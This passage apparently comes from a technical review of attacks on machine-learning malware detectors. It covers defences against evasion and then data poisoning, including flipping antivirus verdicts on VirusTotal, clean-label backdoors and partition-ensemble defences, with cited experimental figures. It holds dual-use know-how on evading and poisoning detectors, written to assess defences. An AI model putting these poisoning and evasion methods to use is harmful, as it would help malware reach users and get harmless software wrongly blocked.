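In Wang and colleagues' test, 38% of the attacked malware evaded their network, although they conclude that it is impossible to craft a sample specifically against it. The attack wasn't especially strong, because it relied on a single guessed mask, which hides most of the useful features from the attacker as well. An attacker could instead average the derivatives over many masks and choose features that matter under most of them, much as an attacker on an ensemble averages the members' logits. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test, so the network may catch less than 62.3% of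 malware from an attacker who plans for the randomness. Verdicts also become less predictable if the mask changes with each scan, since the same file may pass on one computer and fail on another.

### Critical behaviour units

Random removal deletes the attacker's additions and the malware's own behaviour at the same rate. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, tried to delete only the additions. They looked for "behaviour units", short sequences of calls that together serve one purpose, such as opening, reading and closing a file.

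The system first collects sequences of three or more calls from unaltered traces and keeps as units those that best distinguish malicious from benign behaviour. When it receives a new trace, it checks whether the calls of each unit occur in the right order, allowing for gaps. It keeps the calls that belong to a complete unit and discards the rest. For example, if one unit is OpenFile, ReadFile, CloseFile, an attacker might change it to OpenFile, GetTime, ReadFile, LoadFont, CloseFile. The unit is still complete, so the system recovers the original three calls, provided that the two inserted calls belong to no other complete unit. A transformer then learns from the calls inside each unit and from the order of the units.

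The main tests used the 2019 traces from AndroCT, a collection of API call traces from Android apps. A generator trained on benign traces produced fragments that the attack inserted into malicious sequences at random positions, up to 40% in total. The table shows the share of malicious sequences that each system recognised. GuardOL is an older detector that counts how often critical events occur and ignores their order. Zhan and colleagues supplied it with the critical behaviours their own method had found.

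| System | 5% inserted | 20% inserted | 40% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no defence | 93.1% | 79.7% | 60.7% |
| Transformer, no defence | 94.5% | 82.5% | 70.2% |
| LSTM with unit filtering | 98.6% | 94.2% | 81.3% |
| Sequence squeezing | 94.3% | 81.9% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 87.1% | 77.1% |
| GuardOL | 93.5% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Behaviour units, full system | 96.9% | 93.5% | 90.2% |

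Squeezing did little better here than a transformer without a defence. Zhan and colleagues expected this because they regard squeezing as a defence against replaced calls, not against inserted benign ones. Rosenberg and colleagues got good results with squeezing against insertions, but their white-box attack tuned each inserted call to the classifier. The AndroCT attack used typical benign behaviour without tuning, so there was little tuning that squeezing could undo by merging similar calls.

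Most of the benefit of behaviour units seems to come from choosing the right calls. GuardOL, which ignores the order of calls, still came within a point of the full system at 40%. Filtering alone raised the LSTM's detection from 60.7% to 81.3%, although its precision, the share of flagged sequences that were malicious, fell from 99.0% to 93.6%.

The full system's precision also fell, from 99.9% without an attack to 94.4% at 40%. Together with the detection rates, this drop implies that false alarms rose from about 1 to 53 per 1,000 malicious sequences in the test. An attack that alters only malware should not affect false alarms, so either the benign test data or the classifier's settings must have differed between the tests. The detection rates may therefore not be comparable at a fixed FPR.

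The attack was also weaker than those of Rosenberg and colleagues. Its published algorithm inserts fragments until it reaches the limit, without querying the classifier. An attacker who knew about the filter could insert complete units typical of benign software, which the system would keep. Zhan and colleagues report no attack of this kind.

They also tested the method on ADFA-LD, a set of system call traces, where the F1 score fell by 10.4% as insertions rose from 5% to 40%, about twice the fall on the Android data. In another test, with no artificial attack, they trained it on Android apps from 2013 and tested it on apps from 2014 to 2017. The average F1 score was 0.719, compared with 0.691 for DroidSpan, a detector built around access to sensitive Android data. These scores are for whole apps and the 0.923 under the 40% attack is for separate sequences, so they aren't directly comparable,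 but four years of ordinary change in software evidently weakened the method considerably.

### Guarantees for sequences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the classifier's verdict, so defenders don't have to guess the strongest attack. Certified defences tested on call sequences are hard to find. In 2019, Rosenberg and colleagues left out randomised smoothing, a leading certified method, because its guarantee applied to small numerical changes, which make little sense for call sequences.

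*RS-Del* (2023) replaces that guarantee with one for edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two sequences. It classifies randomly shortened copies of the input and combines the verdicts. In tests on MalConv, a static detector that reads a file's raw bytes, it certified files against up to 128 single-byte edits without a significant loss of accuracy. Shortening the copies further did reduce accuracy.

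A simple bound shows why the idea would suit attacks that insert calls, and where it would be weak. Suppose the defender deletes each call with probability *q* and takes a majority vote over many shortened copies. If the attacker inserts *k* calls, a copy loses all of them with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, and what remains is distributed exactly like a shortened copy of the original trace. If a share *p* of the original's copies is classified as malware, the share after the attack is therefore at least *q*<sup>*k*</sup>*p*. The malware verdict is safe while this bound stays above one half. The table assumes a trace of 140 calls and *p* = 0.98.

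| Calls deleted | Calls left on average | Insertions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28 | 3 |
| 90% | 14 | 6 |
| 99% | 1.4 | 66 |

Tarallo needed 27 added calls on average to fool its white-box target, far more than the first two rows cover. The last row covers that many but leaves almost nothing to classify. Longer traces would help, as long as a small random sample of their calls still identified the malware. By the same bound, random feature removal at a deletion rate of 80% provides no guarantee against the attacker who adds ten features, even with a majority vote, because all ten disappear only 11% of the time.

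A robustness certificate for traces would measure distance in calls, but an attacker edits the program, and one line inserted inside a loop can add thousands of calls. Ordinary variation between runs can also exceed the certified distance.

The figures below come from different data and attacks, so they don't rank the defences. Percentages under attack are shares of attacked malware recognised.

| Defence | Data | Attacker's knowledge | Result without attack | Result under attack | Adaptive attack tried? |
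|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing, Rosenberg and colleagues | Windows API calls | White-box and black-box | 90.8% accuracy | 87.0% white-box, 48.6% black-box | Yes, 38.8% |
| Adversarial training, Rosenberg and colleagues | Windows API calls | White-box and black-box | 91.8% accuracy | 48.3% white-box, 12.4% black-box | Yes, 11.2% |
| Adversarial training, Wang and colleagues | Windows audit logs | White-box | 92.7% accuracy | 26.1% | Yes, the attack targeted the retrained network |
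| Random feature removal, Wang and colleagues | Windows audit logs | White-box except for the mask | 93.1% accuracy | 62.3% | Partly, with one guessed mask |
| Critical behaviour units, Zhan and colleagues | Android API calls | Benign traces only | F1 of 0.983 | 90.2% at 40% insertion | No |
| Randomised deletion, *RS-Del* | Static file bytes | Any | No significant loss of accuracy | Certified for up to 128 byte edits | Not needed within the certified distance |

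## How poisoned samples and labels reach a malware classifier

Defences against evasion assume that nobody has tampered with the classifier's training data. An attacker who can plant samples in that data can make the model learn mistakes during training, and so doesn't have to fool it afterwards. Few outsiders can change a vendor's training set directly, but anyone can send files to the services from which vendors collect samples.

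### From a submitted file to a retrained model

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) describe how vendors usually collect training data. Vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes programs that companies write for themselves and many versions of every popular product. Vendors therefore acquire files that strangers have submitted to shared platforms, and add a smaller set that they have vetted themselves. Antivirus engines supply the labels. For a behavioural classifier, a sandbox then runs each file and records a trace. The vendor trains a model on the traces and labels, and repeats the process as malware changes.

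| Step | What an outsider can influence | What the defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Which files arrive, and how many near-copies of each | Which sources to use and which files to collect |
| Antivirus label | The content of the file that the engines scan | How many engines must agree |
| Sandbox run | What the program does while it runs | The sandbox, the time limit and the rule for discarding failed runs |
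| Conversion to features | The calls that appear in the trace | Which calls and arguments the model reads |
| Retraining | Nothing directly | The choice of samples, the model and the tests before release |

Benign and malicious training samples often come from different sources, which affects the errors an outsider can cause. According to *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), researchers typically take benign Android apps from the Google Play Store, which vets them, and malicious ones from VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file. This makes it hard to get malware into the benign class but much easier to get a harmless app into the malicious one.

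Sandboxing can produce a misleading sample even when the label is right, because malware that detects the sandbox and quits leaves a trace with no malicious behavior. Rosenberg and colleagues ran each sample for two minutes in Cuckoo Sandbox, a system that malware authors know well. For *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, they kept only traces with more than 15 calls, partly to exclude malware that had quit this way, and in their 2018 experiments they again filtered out sandbox-resistant malware to avoid contaminating the data. A minimum trace length can't catch malware that behaves normally for a while before quitting.

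### How far an outsider can move a label

In 2021, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* judged it almost impossible for an attacker to control the labels, because several independent antivirus engines label most training files. Severi and colleagues made the same assumption. Two later groups tested it on VirusTotal and found that small changes to a file can alter many engines' verdicts.

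Lan and colleagues altered 160 benign Android apps, and on average 13 of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the alteration, and no engine flagged any of them. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered Windows files, which raised the average number of detections from 0 to 25.9 for 30 benign programs and lowered it from 52.4 to 29.4 for 30 malicious ones.

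Whether these changes produce a wrong label depends on how the defender counts votes. Yang and colleagues report that many data sets label a file as malware if about ten or more engines flag it. The 30% rule from Raff and Nicholas discards files flagged by fewer than 30% of engines, except those that no engine flags. The malware in EMBER, a public data set of features from Windows files, had at least 40 detections per file. The table applies each rule to the averages, so results for individual files could differ.

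| Altered files | Average detections | About 10 engines | More than 30% | At least 40 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign Android apps, Lan and colleagues | 13 of 62 | Malware | Discarded | Not malware |
| Benign Windows programs, Yang and colleagues | 25.9 of about 70 | Malware | Malware | Not malware |
| Windows malware, Yang and colleagues | 29.4 of about 70 | Malware | Malware | Not malware |

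A strict rule would have kept the harmless programs out of the malware class, but it would also have dropped the altered malware, so the classifier would lose some genuine examples. None of the three rules labels the altered malware benign, because a file normally needs very few or no detections to count as benign. On the real service, the evidence is much stronger for attacks that make harmless software look malicious than for attacks that make malware look harmless.

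### Four aims

Lan and colleagues write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. Let *D* be the honest training data and *P* the poison. The defender trains the model *f*<sub>P</sub> that fits both best:

*f*<sub>P</sub> = argmin<sub>f</sub> *L*(*f*; *D* ∪ *P*)

The attacker chooses *P* to maximize *f*<sub>P</sub>'s error on a set of programs *T*. Each of the four common aims corresponds to a different *T*.

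| Aim | Programs in *T* | Effect the attacker wants on other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | All programs | Not applicable |
| Get one malware sample passed | That sample | None |
| Get one benign program blocked | That program | None |
| Plant a backdoor | Any malware that carries a chosen pattern | None |

An attacker needs far fewer poisoned samples to get one program misclassified than to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives each program the majority label of its three nearest training samples. Two wrongly labelled near-copies of a program can then reverse its classification, regardless of the training set's size. To lower accuracy by ten percentage points, the attacker would need to do this for a tenth of all programs. Neural networks and decision trees also adapt to dense groups of similar samples with the same label, although they don't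 classify by a vote among neighbours.

A general loss of accuracy is also easier to notice than an attack on one program, because vendors test a model before release and an attack on one program leaves the test results almost unchanged. Lan and colleagues point out that getting a harmless program blocked can ruin its developer's reputation, and that a state could use this kind of attack to censor software.

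A poisoning attack on a single malware sample requires the attacker to choose the sample before the defender trains the model, and then hold it back until the poisoned model is in use. A backdoor avoids this because the attacker can add the pattern to malware created after training. The 2021 survey also describes a poisoning attack on a whole malware family, which a defender can spot more easily by checking the detection rate for each family.

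### Poisoning with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker who can't influence the labels can still choose or alter the samples. To plant a backdoor, the attacker submits harmless programs that contain an unusual pattern, and the antivirus engines correctly label them benign.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious traces, and a sequence of four calls occurs in two traces of each class. The sequence doesn't help distinguish malware from benign programs. An attacker then submits 40 harmless programs that make those four calls. The sequence now occurs in 42 benign traces and two malicious ones, so about 95% of the traces containing it are benign, and the classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of safety. The attacker then adds the same four calls to real malware to help it evade detection.

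The classifier won't necessarily learn to associate the pattern with benign software. If the 40 programs that carry it are obviously harmless in every other respect, the model can already classify them correctly and the pattern adds little. If they otherwise resemble malware, the pattern may be the best available predictor of their benign label. The choice of programs can therefore matter as much as the choice of pattern.

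### Poisoning groups of similar behaviour

The clearest evidence on behavioural data concerns clustering, which groups malware without labels. Analysts use the groups to recognise new families and write signatures. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that clusters sandbox traces.

Malheur turns each trace into a vector with a 1 for every type of event that occurs, then scales the vector to length 1. The version under attack used single-linkage clustering, which merges two groups if any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. A single added sample can therefore cause two groups to merge if it is close enough to a member of each.

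Suppose one group of malware only writes files and another only contacts servers. With one feature for each activity, their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. The attacker then submits malware that does both. Scaled to length 1, its vector is (0.71, 0.71), which is 0.77 from each of the others. If the tool merges anything closer than 1.0, the new sample causes it to combine the two groups into one.

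Biggio and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on 3,131 malware samples collected up to August 2009, using half to set the merging distance and half for the attack. The attacker knew the data, the features and the algorithm. They built the poison vectors from real malware, adding features but never removing any, so that the malicious behaviour could remain intact.

Adding 2% poisoned samples reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and adding 5% put all the malware in one cluster. If the percentages refer to the half under attack, they amount to about 31 and 78 samples. Adding randomly chosen samples had no effect, because they landed far from everything else and formed their own clusters.

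The attack did less damage to 657 samples from 2013, where the bridges stopped working before all the clusters had merged. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the attacker had fewer features to manipulate in the newer data, although the difference was small (78 compared with 85). They had also switched off Malheur's option to cluster a few representative traces instead of all of them, because that option would have required a different attack. They built the poison only as feature vectors, which did not have to run in a sandbox.

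The experiment covers only general damage because clustering produces no malicious or benign verdict for an attacker to reverse. Studies that poison a classifier trained on API calls or sandbox traces are hard to find. Most of the evidence on the other three aims comes from static detectors.

### Wrong labels in static detectors

An attacker who flips labels at random needs no knowledge of the model, so random errors are a useful baseline. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, trained ten kinds of model to sort malware into seven families from its instruction codes. A support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the training labels were wrong, while a random forest's began to fall almost as soon as labels were flipped.

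The 60% figure is of little use for judging detectors with only two classes. If 60% of a family's labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over six other families, each wrong family gets 10% of the labels and the right one still has 40%. With two classes, all the errors go to the one other class, so the wrong label is in the majority once more than half are flipped. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, tested eight two-class models, and all of them got worse when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

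Lan and colleagues measured the effect of one-directional label errors by giving malicious labels to randomly chosen benign apps in a training set of about 32,000. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1%, averaged over ten runs. MaMaDroid and MalScan, like DREBIN, are static feature sets for Android apps.

| Features and model | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, linear support vector machine | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% |
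| DREBIN, boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| DREBIN, neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| MalScan, random forest | 88.4% | 88.5% | 86.4% |

The abstract's claim that 1% poison is enough for a denial of service is overstated. At this FPR, 1% poison lowered no classifier's score by more than two points. At an FPR of 0.1%, the neural network's score fell further, from 54.9% to 43.3%, but that drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 13.5 points between runs without poison.

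Attacking a single app took much less poison. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok by adding slightly different copies of its feature vector to the training set, labelled as malware. Five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, could make all three DREBIN classifiers flag the real app at an FPR of 1%, while the overall TPR changed by about one point. At an FPR of 0.1%, even 50 copies succeeded no more than half the time. The team assigned the wrong labels itself in these tests to avoid polluting VirusTotal.

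Yang and colleagues combined the two halves of the attack on a larger scale. They took labels from 13 real antivirus engines and called a file benign only if all 13 agreed. Their targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign Windows programs that the classifiers had originally judged correctly. For each target, they created as many as 100 slightly altered copies with the wrong label, added them to the training data, and retrained eight detectors from scratch. They then tested the detectors on the unaltered targets.

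| Copies per target | Poison for one target | Poison for all 60 | Malware passed | Benign programs blocked | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.1% |

The paper's main result is that poisoning 0.06% of the training data per target caused 92.08% of the targets to be misclassified. However, the training data contained all 60 sets of copies at once, so 3.7% of it was poisoned. Yang and colleagues also attacked WannaCry and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software individually, and found that the small amount can be enough by itself. With 100 copies, all eight detectors misclassified both programs. With five copies, four detectors classified WannaCry as benign and six classified the Kaspersky component as malicious.

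Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the poisoning, because the average F1 score on clean files fell only from 97.43% to 97.37% after the attack on all 60 targets. Yang and colleagues tried six defences, with limited success.

The eight detectors use byte statistics, raw bytes, file headers, instruction sequences, graphs of the program's structure, or images made from its bytes, and none uses behavioural features. The experiment also assumes that the defender collects every poisoned file. If a vendor collected only one in ten of the available files, the attacker would have to submit about a thousand copies for the vendor to collect 100, and that many near-copies of one program might attract attention.

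### Backdoors in static detectors

Severi and colleagues planted backdoors without wrong labels. They used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the input features, to find the features that most influenced the verdict. They set a few of these features to chosen values in benign training samples, and later set the same values in malware.

The main tests used the EMBER dataset, with 600,000 labelled training files and 2,351 features. An attacker who could set any feature needed a pattern of only eight. When 1% of the training files were poisoned, a detector built from boosted decision trees recognised less than 3% of the malware that carried the pattern, down from all of it. Accuracy on clean files fell by less than 0.1% on average. Attacking a neural network was harder and required a larger pattern. With the same share of poisoned files, the network recognised about 5% of the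 malware with a 32-feature pattern and 0.75% with a 128-feature pattern.

These attackers could set feature values directly, without producing a file. When Severi and colleagues built a tool that altered real Windows programs, it could use only 17 features, because many others are hashed or depend on one another. With the attacker limited to those 17 features and given no access to the target model, the trees detected 55% of the marked malware and the neural network 57%. If the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous pattern, 1% poison lowered detection by about 11%, and 4% poison lowered it by about 40%.

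*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai, 2020) also used EMBER. Its attack reduced the detection of malware with an implanted pattern from 99.23% to as little as 0%, depending on the amount of poison.

A backdoor's success also depends on which benign files carry it. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) compared random benign files with benign files that resemble malware, at a 1% poisoning rate. With rare values as the pattern, the attack success rate on the 2018 edition of EMBER was 78% for random files and 98% for malware-like ones. On 64-bit Windows files from the 2024 edition, the rates were 16% and 99%. Testing only random files could have made the newer data look fairly safe. Utomo and colleagues restricted the pattern to features that an attacker could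 plausibly change, but did not produce actual programs.

Correctly labelled poison has had less effect on overall accuracy. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) trained a boosted-tree model on data that included files earlier attacks had altered to fool a detector. With 10% poison from several attacks combined, the model detected 83.9% of malware at an FPR of 1% when the altered files were benign and 86.1% when they were malicious. The paper gives no unpoisoned figure for this test. In a smaller test with one attack at a time, the detection rate was 62.4% before poisoning and between 59.6% and 63.8% after it.

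The altered files appear to have kept their correct labels. If so, a weak effect is not surprising, because defenders add such files on purpose in adversarial training.

### What changes when the classifier reads traces

A poisoned sample for a static detector only has to be a readable file. Yang and colleagues did not require their altered copies to work, since the detectors would never execute them. In a sandbox, a broken copy crashes and leaves a short trace or none, so a filter like Rosenberg's would discard it.

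The number of useful poison samples is the number submitted, multiplied by the share that survives each step. Suppose an attacker submits 500 altered copies and the vendor collects 40% of them, or 200. If 86% of these get the wrong label, 172 are left. If 60% of those run properly and leave the intended trace, 103 reach the training set. The 86% is Yang and colleagues' average success rate at getting a single engine to flag a benign program, across the ten engines on which their method worked. The other two rates are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them for behavioural poisoning.

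This problem is hardest for backdoors. The pattern has to consist of calls that occur both when the harmless carrier runs in the vendor's sandbox and later when the malware runs on a user's computer. The variation between runs and machines that hampers evasion could also break up the pattern. However, the attacker has one advantage over someone attempting evasion. The carriers need no malicious function, so the attacker can write them from scratch instead of modifying working malware.

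Wrong labels carry over to behavioural data more easily because the label belongs to the file, and the vendor attaches it to whatever trace the file produces. If a small change alters the engines' verdicts but not the program's behaviour, the classifier receives a genuine trace with a false label. Most of the apps that Lan and colleagues altered could still be installed on emulated phones (19,067 of 20,284), but the team did not compare their behaviour with that of the originals.

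Near-copies may be less useful to an attacker, because programs that behave identically can produce identical features. Stokes and colleagues' data had no duplicate feature vectors, so a hundred such copies would have counted as one sample. Analysts had also checked the malware, which left less room for false labels. If a classifier used whole call sequences, the copies would differ more, and more of them might stay in the training set.

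Dynamic analysis also creates a form of poisoning that has no close static equivalent. When malware behaves harmlessly in the sandbox, its file is correctly labeled malicious, but its trace looks benign. Training on enough of these traces could teach a classifier that normal activity is malicious and raise its false-positive rate, even if no one tampers with the labels. Rosenberg and colleagues removed such samples as accidental contamination. Published tests of deliberate poisoning by this method are hard to find.

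## Weight decay, distillation and ensembles against poisoning

Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft tested weight decay, distillation and voting ensembles, and Huang and colleagues at McAfee tested distillation, but both teams tested only against evasion. The Microsoft team ranked the voting ensemble first, but that ranking does not show how well the defences work against poisoning, because a defence can make the finished model harder to fool without limiting what an attacker did to it during training.

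### Weight decay and one poisoned trace

Weight decay limits how far a few training samples can move a weight. Ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on the squared weight, shows by how much. Suppose a model predicts *wx*, where *x* is 1 if a trace contains a certain call and 0 if it doesn't. The label *y* is +1 for malware and −1 for benign software. Training minimises

Σ (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *wx*<sub>i</sub>)² + λ*w*²

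and setting the derivative to zero gives

*w* = Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>i</sub> / (Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>² + λ)

Three malware traces and no benign traces contain the call, so without a penalty its weight is 3/3 = 1. The attacker then adds one benign-labeled trace that contains the call, which lowers the weight to (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

| Penalty λ | Weight before the attack | Weight after it | Movement |
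|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With the strongest penalty, the poisoned trace moves the weight only a fifth as far as it does without a penalty. But that penalty had already removed three quarters of the weight before the attack, so the call ends up with a lower weight than in the poisoned model without a penalty. The formula shrinks the weight of a rare signal whether it is honest or poisoned. If 300 malware traces contained the call, the same penalty would lower the weight only to 0.97, so the penalty mostly hurts detection of small malware families.

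The protection also fades as the attacker adds samples. In the earlier backdoor example, a four-call pattern appeared in 42 benign traces and two malicious ones after the attacker added 40 harmless carriers. The pattern's weight is −0.91 without a penalty and −0.75 with λ = 9, so the classifier still treats the pattern as strong evidence that a program is benign.

Experiments on neural networks are no more encouraging. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a study in which deep networks fitted their training data perfectly even after the researchers randomised all the labels. Weight decay and dropout did not effectively reduce the harm from wrong labels. Random labels are an extreme case, but targeted poison is probably easier to learn, because near-copies with the same wrong label form a more regular pattern than random labels do.

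Some indirect evidence comes from malware classifiers. Lan and colleagues used altered copies of TikTok to attack a support vector machine, a type of model that normally trains with weight decay. Five copies were enough at an FPR of 1%. At an FPR of 0.1%, even 1,000 copies failed every time, whereas 500 always succeeded against boosted trees. Weight decay may have helped, but the stricter threshold is a simpler explanation, since the support vector machine caught only about 57% of malware at that setting. Lan and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the weight decay, which would have shown whether it helped.

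### What a student learns from a poisoned teacher

If a teacher network was trained on poisoned data, some of the probabilities its student learns from are wrong in the way the attacker intended. The student's errors depend on which files the teacher scores for it.

Defensive distillation trains the student on the teacher's original training set, including any poisoned files, but replaces the labels with the teacher's predicted probabilities. This can correct isolated labeling errors. If one malicious file is accidentally labeled benign among many similar files with correct labels, the teacher may still give it a malware probability of 0.80, and the student learns from that value instead of the wrong label. But if a hundred near-copies have the same wrong label, the teacher may learn to give them a probability of 0.05, and the student then learns to classify them as benign too.

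A defender could have the teacher score a separate set of trusted files instead. Suppose a backdoored teacher scores ordinary malware at 0.97 and malware with the attacker's pattern at 0.03. If none of the trusted files contains the pattern, the student is not trained on any of the 0.03 scores. Clean files can still trigger the error, though. The four-call pattern also occurred in two ordinary malware traces, and if the teacher scored those two as benign, the student would learn part of the backdoor. The trusted files therefore have to be clean and also free of anything that triggers the teacher's errors, which is hard to check without knowing the pattern.

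If the trusted files have reliable labels, the defender can discard any that the teacher labels differently. But a defender with enough reliably labeled files could train on them directly, without the teacher. Distillation is useful here mainly when the trusted set is small or unlabeled.

Defensive distillation hinders some evasion attacks by making the network's output derivatives small, but this does not hinder a backdoor attacker, who already knows which pattern to add. Few published studies test defensive distillation against backdoors in malware classifiers, so the case for or against it rests on this reasoning.

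### Why an ordinary ensemble shares the poison

The members of a voting ensemble usually train on the same data, so every member learns from every poisoned sample. If the poison gives each member a 90% chance of misclassifying the target, independently of the others, a majority vote of three members misclassifies it 97% of the time.

Bagging, an older way to build ensembles, trains each member on a random selection of the data. These selections overlap, so one poisoned sample can affect several members. In a partition ensemble, each member trains on a separate part of the data, which limits the sample to one member. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes such a design in four steps.

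1. A hash function turns each training sample into a number, which decides the sample's partition. The number depends only on the sample itself, so adding one sample never moves another.
2. The defender trains one member on each partition.
3. Training has to be repeatable. Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seed, so that the same partition always produces the same member.
4. The members vote on each new file.

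The guarantee follows by counting. Suppose *a* members vote for the winning verdict and *b* for the other one. An inserted sample changes one partition and hence at most one vote. The worst case for the defender is that each of *r* poisoned samples turns a different winning vote into a losing one, which leaves *a* − *r* votes against *b* + *r*. The verdict stands as long as

*a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, or *r* < (*a* − *b*)/2

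With 4 votes to 1, the limit is 1.5. One poisoned sample can't change the verdict, since it leaves at least 3 votes to 2, but two might. With 81 votes to 20, the limit is 30.5, so it would take at least 31 poisoned samples to change the verdict. Altering or relabelling an existing sample counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one partition and the new version may enter another. The same 81 to 20 verdict is therefore guaranteed to withstand only 15 alterations.

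The defender can apply the rule without a clean copy of the data. If the deployed ensemble votes 81 to 20 and the attacker inserted at most 30 samples, an ensemble trained without those samples would have reached the same verdict. The verdict may still be wrong for reasons other than the poisoning.

For backdoors, the counting starts from the votes on malware that already carries the pattern. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the pattern must not fool an ensemble trained on clean data. A pattern of benign-looking calls might still fool it, as an ordinary evasion attack. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) address this gap by applying a certified defence against evasion to each member of a partition ensemble. They evaluated the combination on malware and images.

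### The price of small partitions

Yang and colleagues attacked each target with poison amounting to 0.06% of the training data, which would be 60 samples in a set of 100,000. The 81 to 20 vote is guaranteed to withstand only 30 poisoned samples, and even a unanimous vote of 101 members would withstand only 50.

An attack that exceeds the limit can still fail, because several poisoned samples may land in the same partition. Sixty samples spread at random over 101 partitions would reach about 45 of them. But if all the members trained on those partitions voted for the attacker's class, the result would change from 81–20 to roughly 45–56. An attacker who knew the hash function could also spread the samples more evenly.

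To cover 60 poisoned samples, the defender needs at least 121 members that all agree, each trained on about 830 samples. If only 80% of the members vote for the winner, the defender needs 201 members, each trained on about 500 samples. If each member is trained on *s* samples, the guarantee covers at most 1/(2*s*) of the training data, however large the data set is.

Members trained on so little data make more mistakes, and close votes have weak guarantees. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images could withstand and still be classified correctly.

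| Data | Members | Images per member | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Adding members to the ensemble improved the guarantee on the easy digits with a small loss of accuracy, but made both the guarantee and the accuracy worse on the photographs. Malware detection could resemble either case, depending on how varied the malware is. Rare families are a particular problem. If a family has only 50 samples and the ensemble has 101 members, at least 51 members, a majority, are trained without any samples from that family.

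Levine and Feizi reduce the loss of accuracy with a second version, in which each member learns from all the files but uses only the labels in its own partition. With 50 members on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 90.9%. Its guarantee covers only changed labels and assumes that the files themselves are trustworthy, so it wouldn't cover the attacks on antivirus labels, which add new files.

Large vendors may be better placed than the percentages suggest. Yang and colleagues used 100 copies per target, and an ensemble of 201 members could guarantee a prediction against that many if all members agreed. With 100 million training files, each member would still have about half a million to train on. It is unclear whether the attacker needs more copies as the data set grows. If the attack works through a local group of near-copies, a hundred might be enough in a much larger data set too, and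 the guarantee would then be practical. Scoring a file with 201 networks takes 201 times as much computation as with one network of the same size, which suits a server better than a user's computer.

### Six defences against wrong antivirus labels

Yang and colleagues tested six defences against their largest attack, which used 100 copies for each of 60 targets. Five rank the training files by how suspicious they look, and the team removed the most suspicious 5% of each class before retraining. The sixth was a partition ensemble with five parts. The table gives the attack success rate when the labels came from 13 antivirus engines.

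| Defence | What it looks for | Published average | Average recomputed from the eight detectors | Range across detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.1% | 92.1% | 87–100% |
| Spectral signature | Files that stand out along the main direction of variation | 86.7% | 87.1% | 73–98% |
| Sphere and slab filtering | Files far from the centre of their class | 86.2% | 85.0% | 70–100% |
| Beatrix | Unusual correlations between a model's internal features | 83.1% | 84.6% | 70–97% |
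| Loss-based filtering | Files with an abnormal training loss | 82.1% | 82.9% | 55–93% |
| SCAn | Signs that a class contains two distinct groups | 84.3% | 84.8% | 67–98% |
| Partition ensemble | Nothing; it separates the data | 86.4% | 86.6% | 74–100% |

The strongest defence, loss-based filtering, still left a published average attack success rate of 82.14%. The published averages don't quite match the results for the individual detectors, but loss-based filtering ranks first by both. Much of its lead comes from one detector that turns programs into images, where the success rate fell from 100% to 55%. The other differences are too small to support a ranking, since one target out of 60 changes the success rate by 1.7 percentage points.

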